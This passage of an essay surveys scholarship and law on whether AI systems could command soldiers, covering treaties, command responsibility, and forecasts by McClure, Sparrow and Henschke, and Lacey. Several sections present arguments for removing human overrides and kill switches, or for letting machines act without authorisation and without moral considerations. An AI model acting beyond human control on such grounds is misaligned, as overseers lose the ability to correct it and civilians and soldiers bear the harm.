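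Better prediction sometimes ends the disagreement. The officer who puts the loss from a failed attack at 20 should attack whenever the chance of success is above two thirds, and the one who puts it at 30 should attack whenever the chance is above three quarters. If new photographs raised the chance to 0.8, both would attack. But if the far bank belonged to a neutral country that the government wanted to keep out of the war, success might do more harm than good, and then even certain success would not justify the attack.

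The distinction is less sharp than the formula implies, because part of the difference between 20 and 30 is itself a prediction. A machine might estimate well how much losing the company will weaken the division next week, since that is a question of fact, but how to weigh the soldiers' lives against the bridge is not a factual question. The more a payoff depends on later military effects, the more of it a good enough predictor could estimate.

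The economic part of the argument is that when something gets cheaper, demand grows for whatever goes with it, as cheap bread sells more butter. Cheap prediction makes data and judgement more valuable, and both are scarce in war. In the 2020 essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks accordingly:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
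| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Only some of a commander's decisions belong in the bottom right of the table. A lieutenant colonel has to decide about fuel and ammunition as well as the empty bridge. The table is better for sorting decisions than jobs, and it leaves room for machines to take over many of the decisions commanders now make. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to respond to good predictors by corrupting the data these use or changing the problem, which would move some decisions back towards the bottom right.

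### Whose values?

A machine needs values before it can choose, and people could provide them, as Goldfarb and Lindsay accept. If someone can define the conditions for each action in advance, one human judgement can govern many cases, and then "The commander commands, and the machines faithfully execute." For example, a brigade commander could set the penalty for a failed crossing at 30 and let a machine apply that figure at every bridge.

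They doubt that this works when cases vary widely. They compare it to medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, but patients with diabetes or depression need different things, so a doctor has to decide each time. A failed crossing might count as a loss of 30 on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday, when no reserves are left.

Alternatively, the machine could learn the values from people's choices. An officer who attacks whenever the chance of success is above three quarters, and holds whenever it is lower, is acting as though failure is three times as bad as success is good. A program could work this out from enough past decisions, and judgement would then be one more thing it predicts. But the program would copy officers' mistakes along with their values, officers disagree with one another, and the past may contain nothing like the case at hand. Shattuck's experiment with company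 commanders suggests that people aren't especially good at predicting judgement either.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's framework doesn't exclude any of this. They call their model of decisions "agnostic about implementation" in a passage of the 2022 article reproduced by the website OODA Loop, meaning that people, organisations or machines could carry out any part of it. The case for keeping judgement human rests on their further claims that judgement in war is too hard to specify and that machines do not understand why a prediction matters. Lindsay left open whether parts of judgement can be automated in comments to Georgia Tech, where he works.

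If machines can acquire values, someone has to choose which. Those who might choose at the bridge include the lieutenant colonel, the brigade commander, the government and the system's manufacturer, and they may not agree. The lieutenant colonel also serves a purpose that somebody else chose, so this does not sharply distinguish machines from officers. But an army has thousands of officers, each with a slightly different sense of what a company's lives are worth, while one setting, good or bad, could govern every machine at once. Goldfarb and Lindsay observe that fixing judgement in advance strengthens the incentive to concentrate decisions at the top.

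### Johnson's case for better commanders

James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at Aberdeen, uses both lines of argument. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) builds on the American officer John Boyd's description of decision making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In a summary for CSIS, an American think tank, Johnson objects that enthusiasts for automation, who tend to value the cycle for speed, neglect orientation, the stage at which experience, culture and emotion shape how people interpret what they observe. Johnson writes that humans, unlike machines, reason abductively and can reflect on their own thinking, and so can adapt to novel situations. A crisis between nuclear powers is the extreme case, because there is so little data on nuclear war that a machine would have to learn from simulations.

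Johnson concludes that AI will make human commanders more important. Somebody has to judge whether a machine's prediction is reliable, notice when changed circumstances require altering the system, and deal with unintended consequences. Much of this would fall to what the American general Charles Krulak called "strategic corporals", junior leaders whose actions on the spot can have strategic effects. But a general with a live picture of the battlefield will be tempted to interfere in small decisions. Junior officers would then get less practice at hard choices and be less ready to make them when the radio link failed.

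Johnson is less confident than Goldfarb and Lindsay that people can keep prediction and judgement separate. Because of automation bias, people can act on a machine's prediction before considering how much the outcomes matter. Johnson gives reasons to expect that good human judgement will become more valuable and that humans will exercise less of it, which complicates the claim that commanders will matter more.

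The weakest part of the case is its contrast between "linear" algorithms and the non-linear chaos of war. Neural networks, the basis of most current machine learning, are non-linear functions, and their developers can retrain them. Chaos makes prediction hard for people too. Johnson admits that human decisions in such conditions are "far from perfect" and claims only that people's experience and psychology give them "a sporting chance". Showing whether that chance is better than a machine's would require comparing the two, and a description of war doesn't provide that comparison.

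But the conclusion is still popular with military educators. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026), a U.S. Army War College study, says in its foreword that replacing military judgement with faster computation will not bring an advantage in decision making.

Johnson limits the argument to narrow AI, and imagines future wars between AIs with their own objectives, in which strategic corporals and meddling generals would both be obsolete. Johnson also does not think that machines' shortcomings will keep them out of command. In an essay for the European Leadership Network, Johnson warns that automating the decision cycle would make AI a strategic actor in its own right, and calls this the "AI commander" problem. Johnson's proposed safeguards include limiting the authority of AI systems and having human operators approve their decisions.

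## The view that only an answerable person may hold command

On this view, command is an office, like a judge's, and only someone whom others can call to account may hold it. An army could therefore refuse to put a machine in command even after finding that it makes better decisions than any of the army's generals. Arguments about creativity and abduction get weaker as machines improve, but this one doesn't, because it concerns what happens after the decision, when a court, a superior or the families of the dead want somebody to answer for it.

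### What the treaties require

Arguments for this view usually start from a phrase in the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (National Security Archive, 1907), one of the Hague Conventions. The first article of its annexed regulations extends the rights and duties of war to militias and volunteer corps that wear a recognisable emblem, carry arms openly, obey the laws of war and are commanded by "a person responsible for his subordinates". Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, which determines who counts as a prisoner of war, repeats the phrase. Policinski (2023), in a presentation on the updated commentaries to the Geneva Conventions, lists members of the armed forces separately from members of irregular forces under that article, and the condition about a commander applies to the irregular forces.

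Military lawyers often apply the requirement of responsible command to all lawful combatants. Pyle (2019) does so in *The Culture of Command*, as do Corn (2015), in *Contemplating the true nature of the notion of “responsibility” in responsible command*, and many others who write about the right to fight. The 1907 and 1949 texts don't state so broad a requirement. The 1907 regulations even protect inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader, have had no time to organise, and so may have no commander. The drafters probably thought it unnecessary to specify that a regular army has human commanders. Other articles presuppose this, such as the one obliging "the officer in command" to try to warn a town before bombarding it.

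Additional Protocol I of 1977 covers every armed force of the states that have joined it, but its wording is less personal. In the text that the United Nations provides, Article 43 describes forces "under a command responsible to that Party for the conduct of its subordinates", with "a command" and "its" replacing the earlier "a person" and "his".

| Provision | Who commands | What the provision governs |
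|---|---|---|
| Hague Regulations, Article 1 | "a person" | Militias and volunteer corps |
| Third Geneva Convention, Article 4 | "a person" | Prisoner-of-war status of irregular forces |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 43 | "a command" | What counts as a state's armed forces |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 87 | "military commanders" | The duty to prevent and report breaches |
| Rome Statute, Article 28 | "military commander or person effectively acting as" one | Criminal liability for subordinates' crimes |

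Under the method of interpretation that Policinski summarises, a treaty's words have their ordinary meaning, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The context of "a command" suggests that it means people rather than a machine. Article 43 also requires a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war, and Article 87 obliges states to make their commanders teach subordinates the rules and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings against those who break them.

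But the Protocol doesn't specify what rank the person must hold. If a program commanded the battalion at the bridge and a human general commanded the division, the soldiers would arguably still be under a command responsible to their state. However, Article 87 gives commanders duties "commensurate with their level of responsibility", which suggests that each level should have somebody who can have duties. The texts were clearly written on the assumption that there is a human somewhere in the chain of command, but it is uncertain whether they require one at every level.

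Armies have a practical reason not to test whether a machine can exercise responsible command. According to Corn, lawful combatant status depends on such command. An enemy can try captured fighters who lack that status merely for fighting. If a court decided that a machine-led battalion had no responsible command, the battalion's soldiers could lose their protection because of an appointment they had no part in.

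### A machine commander on trial

Command responsibility is the doctrine that makes commanders criminally liable for subordinates' crimes they failed to prevent or punish. According to the ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, it is customary law in civil wars as well as international ones, so it binds states that have not signed the relevant treaties. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, contains a detailed version. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, identify three main elements:

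1. The commander had effective control over the subordinates, meaning the real ability to prevent or punish their crimes.
2. The commander knew, or should have known, that they had committed crimes or were about to.
3. The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation.

The Statute also requires a causal link between the crimes and the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

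Suppose an army appoints a program to command a battalion, and one of the battalion's companies shoots prisoners. A patrol reports the killings. The program files the report but takes no action, and the next day the same company shoots more prisoners.

The program could well have had effective control. The trial judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose conviction the appeal judges later overturned, looked for powers such as giving orders that troops follow, moving units, and replacing or disciplining people. An army could give a program all of these powers, provided the soldiers obeyed it.

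Knowledge looks like a harder element, because the Statute defines it as awareness, and many people would deny that a machine is aware of anything. But the words "should have known" don't require awareness. Buchan and Tsagourias read them as a negligence standard that covers commanders who fail to find out what their troops are doing. A reasonable commander would have acted on the patrol's report. The program could also have disarmed the company or called in the military police, which might have saved the second day's victims.

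So the program could meet every element on the list, and a prosecutor would still have no case. Article 25, in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, limits the court's jurisdiction to "natural persons", meaning human beings, not companies or states. The program was able to do what the law asks of a commander, but the court couldn't try it because it isn't human. A better program might read every patrol report within seconds and refer each suspicious one to the police, which would protect prisoners better than a tired officer who doesn't get to the reports until Friday. It would carry out a commander's legal duties but wouldn't be liable if it neglected them.

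The prosecutor would turn next to the brigade commander, who is human and has authority over the same soldiers, but the machine makes this case harder too. The Bemba judges also listed signs that a commander lacks effective control, including intermediaries who get in the way and a different, exclusive authority over the troops. A defence lawyer could argue that the program was both. The radio was also out on Wednesday, which is the kind of situation mission command is for. A human lieutenant colonel would have been there to answer for the whole battalion. With a program in the post, each company commander answers only for one company, so nobody present answers for the battalion.

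A crime that starts with the machine's own order raises a different problem. Suppose the program orders artillery fire that will kill far more civilians in a village than the military gain could justify, and the gunners don't know that anyone is there. Most crimes in the Statute require intent and knowledge, so the gunners may not have committed one, and the program can't have, because it isn't a person. The brigade commander may then have no subordinate's crime to answer for.

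Buchan and Tsagourias would extend the doctrine of command responsibility by treating an autonomous weapon as a subordinate. They argue that, like a soldier, it works within a system of orders, supervision and correction. The ethicist Alex Leveringhaus, whom Pyle quotes, objects that the doctrine by definition governs relations between humans, and that a machine has no place in the relationships of authority and obedience that make up a chain of command. The treaties' wording is mixed. The Protocol refers to a subordinate as "he", whereas Article 28 of the Statute refers to crimes by "forces".

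The extension works best for a machine that a human can test, restrict, watch and switch off. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander would have no effective control over a machine pursuing a goal outside its orders, but they say a reasonable commander wouldn't deploy a machine that was untested or unpredictable. They also reject technical ignorance as an excuse. The natural place to look for fault is therefore the decision to appoint the machine. A brigade commander who put an untested program in charge of a battalion would have to justify that decision even if the radio failed an hour later.

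Under Article 33, a superior's order excuses a soldier only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey it and didn't know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. If a program cannot be a "superior", gunners under its command lose a defence they would have had under a human officer. If it can, its orders may excuse a soldier's crime, but no court can punish the program for giving them.

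### Policies about weapons

National policies also require human responsibility, but nearly all of them are about weapons. The best known is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, quotes the 2012 version, under which a weapon's design must leave its users "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept this requirement when it reissued the directive in 2023. The policy the British government set out in 2022 rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

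In the Paris declaration of February 2025, a group of states promised to maintain human control over weapons that use AI and affirmed that responsibility can never pass to machines. Miller reports that at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the American delegation objected that the phrase "meaningful human control" was ambiguous and preferred to ask whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. A draft that states were negotiating there in 2025 used both ideas, calling for context-appropriate human judgement and control. China submitted a paper to the same talks that, according to Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, likewise affirms that humans must remain responsible for military uses of AI.

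These policies could place few limits on a machine commander. If the program orders a human company to the ford, and the soldiers decide for themselves what to shoot at, people exercise judgement over every use of force while a machine directs the battalion. The Paris declaration is more relevant because it also mentions a responsible chain of command. But that phrase is ambiguous in the same way as the Protocol's "a command", since a chain can be responsible as a whole without a person at every link.

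Miller does connect the two subjects, by defining meaningful human control as whatever control responsible command requires. A commander must be able to understand what a machine can and can't do and pass this on to the troops, to limit at least the time and area in which it operates, and to investigate when it does something unexpected, but doesn't have to control each pull of the trigger. Miller is writing about weapons, but a brigade commander could meet the same three conditions with a program in charge of a battalion, by studying its test results, confining it to one stretch of river until Thursday night and keeping its records. Applied this way, the standard would let a machine run the battle under a responsible human.

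### Masters and pilots

Civil law has dealt for longer with captains who answer for a vessel that something else is steering. Early on 17 June 2017, the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a merchant ship, the ACX Crystal, near Japan, and seven sailors died. The captain was not on the bridge, and the officer in charge there failed to give way and, contrary to standing procedure, did not call him. The Navy removed the captain from command and began a court-martial, but later dropped the charges for reasons unrelated to their merits.

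Pyle imagines the same collision with an automated system on the bridge and argues that the captain should answer for that too, since it would be odd to hold captains responsible for an unpredictable human officer who breaks the rules but excuse them for a machine that behaves as its programmers intended. The comparison is persuasive for a simple autopilot but weaker for a system that learns or handles unfamiliar situations, because its behaviour may be harder to predict than an officer's. Pyle also acknowledges the objection that captains train their officers and decide whom to trust with the night watch, but may have almost no influence over software that a contractor wrote.

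The Navy's practice is much stricter than criminal law. A captain can lose command of a ship without committing a crime, because the Navy holds captains responsible for the state of the whole crew. Pyle distinguishes this "responsibility of command" from the international doctrine of command responsibility. The distinction matters for machines because an army that worries about gaps in criminal law can still decide, as a matter of professional discipline, that whoever appoints a program is responsible for everything it does.

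By 2023, International Maritime Organization committees working on a code for autonomous merchant ships had agreed that every such ship should have a human master, however automated it was, but that the master might not need to be on board. Several masters could take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at a time. The organisation planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and bring a mandatory one into force in 2032.

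In aviation, international rules make the pilot in command responsible for operating the aircraft, whether or not that pilot is handling the controls. An autopilot can fly most of the route while the pilot remains in command. But aviation may be moving away from making a single person answerable. In August 2025 the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for drones flying beyond their operators' sight that would place responsibility mainly on the operating company. The company would appoint supervisors, and the flights would not need a traditional pilot.

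The drone proposal is the hardest of these examples to reconcile with the view that an individual must always be answerable, but it is also the least like war. Everyone agrees that a parcel drone crash is a failure, and insurers and regulators can put a price on it. A battalion commander may have to accept the deaths of soldiers and civilians even when everything goes to plan, and anyone who wants an explanation will ask whether those deaths were justified.

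### Records and accountability

Filler (2026) accepts that a machine may be better placed than a general to explain a decision, because it can log all the information it used and every option it rejected, but denies that this amounts to accountability. Traceability is the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, whereas accountability is a moral and legal condition in which a particular human being must answer for the consequences. A complete log of the artillery order would show which map the program used and how many civilian deaths it estimated. The log would be excellent evidence at a trial, but it wouldn't establish who should be tried.

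Filler also points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, so machines' opacity doesn't by itself destroy accountability. Filler sees a greater danger in a "moral car wash", in which layers of calculation and confidence scores let leaders feel that a system, rather than they themselves, authorised the killing. The remedy is to make responsibility follow authority. Commanders may delegate the execution of a task to a machine only if they understand when it is reliable, set its limits and take responsibility for the result.

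The distinction between a log and an answer is sound. It doesn't by itself show that machines can't be accountable, because Filler already defines accountability in terms of a human being, much as Pigeau and McCann define command. The distinction is useful in practice as a warning to armies that might buy a good recording system and believe they have dealt with responsibility.

The moral case involves more than having someone to punish. Filler thinks guilt and hesitation restrain violence, and that people who feel neither will find killing too easy. Many also think it is an indignity for an algorithm to decide someone's death, because even enemies owe each other recognition as human beings. Others reply that the victim would rather be alive, and that using a more discriminating machine shows more respect for life than relying on a frightened officer. The indignity argument also applies less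 to command decisions, such as where to put the reserve, than to choosing targets.

Filler concedes that refusing to use AI can also be blameworthy when AI would have spared civilians or protected friendly troops. Suppose a certain kind of operation kills 60 people on average under a human commander and 40 under a program. An army that insists on human decisions for the sake of accountability then accepts an average of 20 more deaths per operation. An officer could hold command and follow the program's advice, which would prevent most of those extra deaths. But an officer who always follows it without thinking is the procedural approver that Filler regards as no safeguard.

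### Whether another arrangement could serve

A critic may say that this law can be changed. Article 97 of the United Nations text allows any party to the Protocol to propose amendments, and states that wanted machine commanders could amend the Protocol to allow them. This is a good reply to anyone who argues only that the law forbids machine commanders. A defender of the rule has to explain its purpose and why nothing else would achieve it.

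Corn gives the clearest account of why the law of war requires a responsible commander, meaning one who prepares a unit to fight effectively and within legal limits. Obedience isn't enough, since the Japanese troops who captured Nanking, one of Corn's examples, followed orders and committed atrocities. The rule is meant to ensure that somebody with power over the troops trains them, watches them and stops them when they break the law. The prospect of punishment supports this aim by giving that person a reason to act.

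States could instead rely on their own liability, which the same Hague treaty established in 1907. It made a state responsible for everything the members of its armed forces did and liable, where appropriate, to pay compensation. Article 91 of the Protocol repeats the rule. But compensation paid years later gives nobody at the ford a reason to protect the prisoners. Both treaties also contain provisions on commanders, which suggests that the drafters didn't think compensation from the state was enough.

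Dividing the office is more promising. A program could choose the course of action and direct the companies while a human officer kept the powers that matter most in law: to set limits, receive reports of crimes, discipline soldiers and stop the program. The officer would be responsible for protecting prisoners and could be prosecuted for failing to prevent or punish crimes. But the officer could become a figurehead, like the captain at the airfield with twenty seconds and one switch. The doctrine of command responsibility guards against this, because a court can't convict someone who lacked the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. An army that wants its officer to be answerable therefore has to give that officer enough information, time and power to intervene, though it can still let the program make tactical decisions such as where to send the reserve.

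## The view that machines can and will command

Some writers think machines could do everything a commander does, and several expect competition between armies to put machines in charge even if nobody wants that. The philosophical groundwork is much older than language models. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, argued that we should test how well a computer makes decisions, much as we would test a physician.

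### The ability to decide and the power to decide

Moor uses "decision" in a fairly demanding sense, which includes looking for possible courses of action and evaluating them before choosing one. An early checkers program did all of this. It looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and improved the formula by playing many games, some against itself. It later beat a champion. Moor doesn't think decisions have to be conscious, since people make them while driving through heavy traffic and thinking about something else.

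Moor distinguishes the power to make decisions from the ability to make them. He argues that a critic who said the people using computers make the decisions would be confusing the two. Many Americans may be able to make a president's decisions, but only one has the power to make them, and that power comes from an election. Similarly, an army could give a program the power to commit a battalion's reserve, and the program would make that decision even though people gave it the power. The argument that only an answerable person may hold command concerns this power, not the ability.

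The evidence needed to show ability depends on the kind of decision. If someone keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters whether they can explain how. But there is no clear record of right and wrong answers for a professor's grades, so a critic has to examine the professor's reasons. Moor gives the example of MYCIN, a computer program that used more than 200 rules to recommend antibiotics and could explain how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

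Command involves both kinds of decision. Officers can agree that a division got across the river and still disagree about whether the crossing was worth the loss of a company. A machine commander would therefore need a long record from varied exercises, as well as reasons that experienced officers could examine. In 1979, Moor thought it an open question whether computers would ever match people at most kinds of decision.

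Moor rejects the general limits that computers should never make decisions people want to make, decisions people make better, or decisions people can't override. Against the last limit, Moor imagines that computers drive more safely than people and that accidents rise sharply whenever passengers take over. In that case there would be a strong moral argument for removing the override.

Moor accepts one limit, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. Moor also holds that people remain responsible for asking how competent a computer is, what evidence shows this, and why it should decide instead of a person.

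A later reply, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that this limit is impossible to respect because values are too intertwined with computers' decisions. An army rarely changes its basic values in the middle of a battle, but a program that has to weigh soldiers' lives against the bridge in a case nobody foresaw is still setting a priority among values.

### McClure's machine commander

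McClure (2000), an engineer and lieutenant colonel in the U.S. Air Force, applied the question to the military in *Technology and Command*. McClure described a "machine commander" that would make decisions and carry them out, whereas earlier systems had only advised, and assumed that one would soon be feasible. Military simulations and planning software would supply its "mind", and since software can be copied, a backup could take over at once if the enemy destroyed the original.

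The main argument is that battles are becoming too fast for people to command. McClure defines a commander's characteristic time as the time taken to observe, orient, decide and act once. The battlefield's characteristic time is set by the pace of events. When the commander is faster than the battlefield, results are roughly proportional to effort, so doubling the force might halve the time needed to reach an objective. When the commander is slower, small differences can have enormous effects, and it becomes hard to tell what is causing what. McClure thought the battlefield's characteristic time was about a day and heading for less than an hour. People can't think much faster than they do, but a machine could decide at such short intervals that events within each one stayed predictable.

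How much a machine's speed matters depends on what else takes time. Suppose the enemy at the ford needs 60 minutes to get across and the reserve needs 40 minutes to march there. If an officer takes five minutes to decide, the reserve arrives 15 minutes before the enemy is across. If a machine decides in a second, it arrives about 20 minutes before. The extra five minutes are useful, but the march still takes 40. However, five minutes is far too long to decide how to respond to an incoming missile.

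By McClure's own account, the battlefield's characteristic time gets longer at higher levels of command, and seasons or holy months can set the pace of strategy. The argument from speed therefore supports letting a machine run a missile battery much more strongly than it supports replacing a general with one.

McClure also argues that mission command wastes scarce resources. In experiments with flatter hierarchies, troops used up precision munitions too quickly. A machine that could follow the whole battlefield might ration them better by directing every unit itself, which would make the lieutenant colonel's initiative unnecessary as well as the general's. But this depends on working communications, and at the bridge the radio failed. The army could put a copy of the program in the battalion's headquarters, but that copy would have to decide with partial information, as the lieutenant colonel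 did.

McClure expects resistance on four grounds: responsibility, legal authority, creativity and empathy with the troops. Of these, McClure calls responsibility "an intractable problem". The proposed safeguard is a human supervisor with a kill switch, who would have to notice a mistake and act in time. Yet McClure observes that the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles, reacts so fast that human intervention would be irrelevant or could make things worse.

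### Centaurs and minotaurs

The defence writer Paul Scharre coined the term "centaur warfighting" for teams in which people direct machines, after the mythical creature with a human head and a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect the reverse to be more common. A minotaur has a bull's head on a human body, and in their minotaur teams a machine directs people. Their argument has five steps:

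1. War involves thinking tasks, such as identifying targets and ranking them, and bodily tasks, such as crossing mud, loading guns and clearing buildings.
2. AI is better at the thinking tasks than robots are at the bodily ones, and it is improving faster.
3. It will therefore often be easier to replace the people who give directions than the people who lift and carry.
4. Teams that divide the work this way will make faster decisions, win more battles and lose fewer of their own soldiers.
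5. Armies will therefore have strong military and moral reasons to put people under the direction of machines.

Sparrow and Henschke think people overlook this because the best-known military robots fly, and aircraft don't have to climb stairs or pick things up. At sea, software could plausibly choose a ship's route, run its air defences and rank its targets, while people would still have to load the weapons and service the engines.

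Their main civilian example is Amazon's warehouses. Software decides what to ship and tells workers through handheld devices what to collect and where to find it. It also decides where to store the goods, and because nothing has a fixed place, the workers couldn't find anything without it. In long-haul trucking, software assigns the loads and routes, sensors report each driver's speed and performance, and the system may penalise a driver automatically.

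In war, a gun crew might haul and load a gun that a computer aims and fires. Infantry might wear headsets that mark threats and suggest plans. Sparrow and Henschke expect automation bias to make soldiers defer to these suggestions. A soldier who overrules a generally reliable system puts the whole squad at risk, so its advice may come to have the "psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". They suspect that some automatic guns that nominally keep a human in the loop are already minotaurs, because the operator is unlikely to contradict the machine.

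An AI general is the furthest extension of the idea. Sparrow and Henschke say one is not yet feasible because simulations don't represent weapons, units and terrain accurately enough. If simulations improved, a machine could learn to direct a campaign by playing it many times, as machines have learned to play games.

### Is directing people the same as commanding them?

The instructions a device gives a warehouse worker are very different from the order to hold the bridge. They specify the item and the shelf and leave the worker almost nothing to decide. Pigeau and McCann would call this control. The system also has no authority of its own, because a worker who ignores it answers to the company. The trucking software is a little closer to command, since it can impose penalties.

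The civilian cases therefore show that machines can direct people through well-specified tasks. Armies have many such tasks, especially in supply. The cases are much weaker evidence that a machine could lead a company of soldiers that has to improvise. Sparrow and Henschke mostly treat "control, supervision, or command" as one category. That is reasonable if the question is who makes the decisions, but someone who thinks only humans can command could still accept much machine control.

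Sparrow and Henschke also concede that whether a team is a minotaur or a centaur can depend on where one draws its boundary. A squad led by an AI is a minotaur, but if a human captain commands the AI, the company may look like a centaur. Even an AI general would presumably take its war aims from civilian leaders. Their forecast contradicts the claim that only humans can command squads or battalions, but it allows for a human at the top.

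Commanders already have duties to avoid killing their own side by mistake and not to expose troops to unnecessary risk. The moral argument for minotaurs is that if a machine is better at both, commanders may be obliged to let it direct the fighting. This holds only if the machine actually saves lives. Both duties also concern only friendly forces, so a program that shelled villages to protect its own soldiers would satisfy them and still be unacceptable.

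Sparrow and Henschke take seriously the objections to machine command, including the worry that a machine might treat soldiers as cannon fodder. If the worry is about waste, evidence that fewer soldiers die under machine command would answer it. But some people think a machine shouldn't gamble with human lives at all, however few soldiers die. Following Kant, they may say that a machine cannot respect soldiers as ends in themselves. Or they may say that a machine's power over people is always arbitrary, because it can't take part in giving and asking for reasons.

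The reply is that soldiers are in much the same position under human officers, who sometimes have to sacrifice them and whose power over them is arguably arbitrary too. This seems to overlook that a court or an inquiry can make an officer justify a decision, which checks arbitrary power. A program that gave reasons, as MYCIN did, would meet part of the objection, but nobody could hold it accountable for them. Sparrow and Henschke still sense something wrong in letting machines send people to their deaths, because it seems to imply that machines matter more than people. They suspect that the law will hold a human further up the chain of command responsible for a machine's decisions.

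Sparrow and Henschke think that societies that forbid minotaurs will urgently need robots to do the physical work, and that the software for those robots may also lead to better machine strategists. These societies will need a clearer account of why machines shouldn't direct people. That account would probably count against autonomous weapons too, since it is hard to see why a machine should be allowed to kill people if it isn't allowed to give them instructions. The societies will also have to consider an international ban, and what to do if other countries field minotaurs anyway.

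### Lacey's last human order

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, expects machines to direct the early fighting in future wars and to do most of it. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that AI will entirely control the decisive first engagements, and that any country that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. His prediction depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as good as people at every cognitive task, or on something close to it that is specialised for war.

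Lacey imagines a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets. If it loses 1,000 drones attacking the first target, a tactical program reassigns some of the remaining 9,000. If it loses nearly all its drones, a higher program sends more from elsewhere, and programs at the top may abandon the operation for a better opportunity. Higher programs can override lower ones, so the programs form a chain of command without people.

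Before the war, officers and machines together write a commander's intent, test it in thousands of simulations and keep it up to date. Lacey says that once the system receives this intent, the commander gives no other orders. The document would probably run to tens of thousands of pages, whereas under U.S. doctrine a commander's intent is a short statement. Lacey expects the machines to pursue it "ruthlessly and without moral or humane considerations", so it would have to include every scruple that past plans left to human commanders.

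The length of the document is a problem for Lacey's argument. A system as capable as Lacey imagines should be able to work out that an order to hold the bridge also requires defending the ford. If it needs tens of thousands of pages to get such things right, it lacks something a good lieutenant colonel has. Lacey could answer that the machine would understand people's scruples but not care about them, so the pages supply values rather than competence. But officers would then have to anticipate every moral problem of a war before it began. McClure similarly criticises the scripted battle plans associated with Frederick the Great for adapting badly to unforeseen events.

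Lacey's one exception is the decision to start a war, which must remain human because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war. But military systems must be ready to defend themselves without authorisation if the enemy attacks first, or the decisive battles may be over before a president can decide anything.

This exception is smaller than it looks, because something has to judge whether the enemy has attacked, and false alarms distort that judgement. A machine that mistook an accident for an attack could start a war while following Lacey's rule. The rule keeps people in charge when a government can deliberate for weeks about when to attack, but not when it believes it is already under attack.

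The exception also implies that a mistake can sometimes do more harm than a delay. Speed alone therefore can't settle who should make other decisions with similar stakes, such as whether to strike a base in a neutral country or the early-warning radar of a nuclear power. Lacey would presumably say that there is no time for such distinctions once the shooting starts. That may be true of the first hours, but Lacey also expects that the loser may fight on and soldiers will then have to take and hold ground, which would leave people time to make at least some of these decisions.

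### What competition can show

McClure, Sparrow and Henschke, and Lacey all rely on competition, which is better evidence about what armies will do than about what machines can do. Two rivals might each automate their headquarters because they fear the other will, even if neither system is any good. And an army whose machines make bad decisions quickly may lose sooner. Lacey's claim that armies with humans in the loop will lose therefore assumes that the machines are competent, so it can't be used to prove that they are.

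The outcome of competition would be real evidence, though. If machine-led forces kept beating human-led forces of equal strength in unfamiliar situations, the machines would pass the kind of test Moor had in mind.

### A headquarters with no people

Ellis (2025), a consultant, asks in *What are all these people doing here?* what would stop an army from running a headquarters without any staff or commander. Ellis presented this thought experiment, the "Zero Person Headquarters", at a conference on command and control in Stockholm. In it, computers perform every function of a fairly senior headquarters, which communicates as usual with the headquarters above, below and beside it, and with outsiders such as the host government, aid organisations and the press. Possible benefits include faster responses, a smaller supply burden and fewer people for the enemy to kill.

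Ellis then asks whether this could work, and whether people would be needed only today or always. The list of challenges is long:

- leadership, legal responsibility and ethical judgement
- public communication and trust, and diplomacy with other organisations
- scaling the system up and connecting it with others
- the loss of tacit human knowledge and the effect on military careers
- support for the computers, and AI capabilities that do not exist yet

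These obstacles are of different kinds. Engineers might solve the problems of scale and connection. The effect on careers gives officers a reason to dislike the idea, but doesn't show that the headquarters would fail. Legal responsibility could rule out the headquarters even if it worked perfectly. The loss of tacit knowledge would get worse over time, because an army that stopped training staff officers would eventually have nobody able to take over from the machines or judge their performance.

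Ellis thinks researchers have been too cautious, because they usually automate one small step and assume that a human operator will stay. Ellis also objects to judging AI's faults against an idealised human, since human staffs are biased, make mistakes and need rest, and losing them does serious harm. This is a fair criticism of people who say that AI can't command because it makes errors. But the thought experiment is a way to find out where people are needed, and it doesn't show that they aren't needed at all.

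### China's virtual commander

Chinese military researchers have built a machine that holds supreme command, but only in war games. *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* (Chen, 2024) reports that a team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing created a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University. The college confines it to a laboratory. China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, and only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission may mobilise them.

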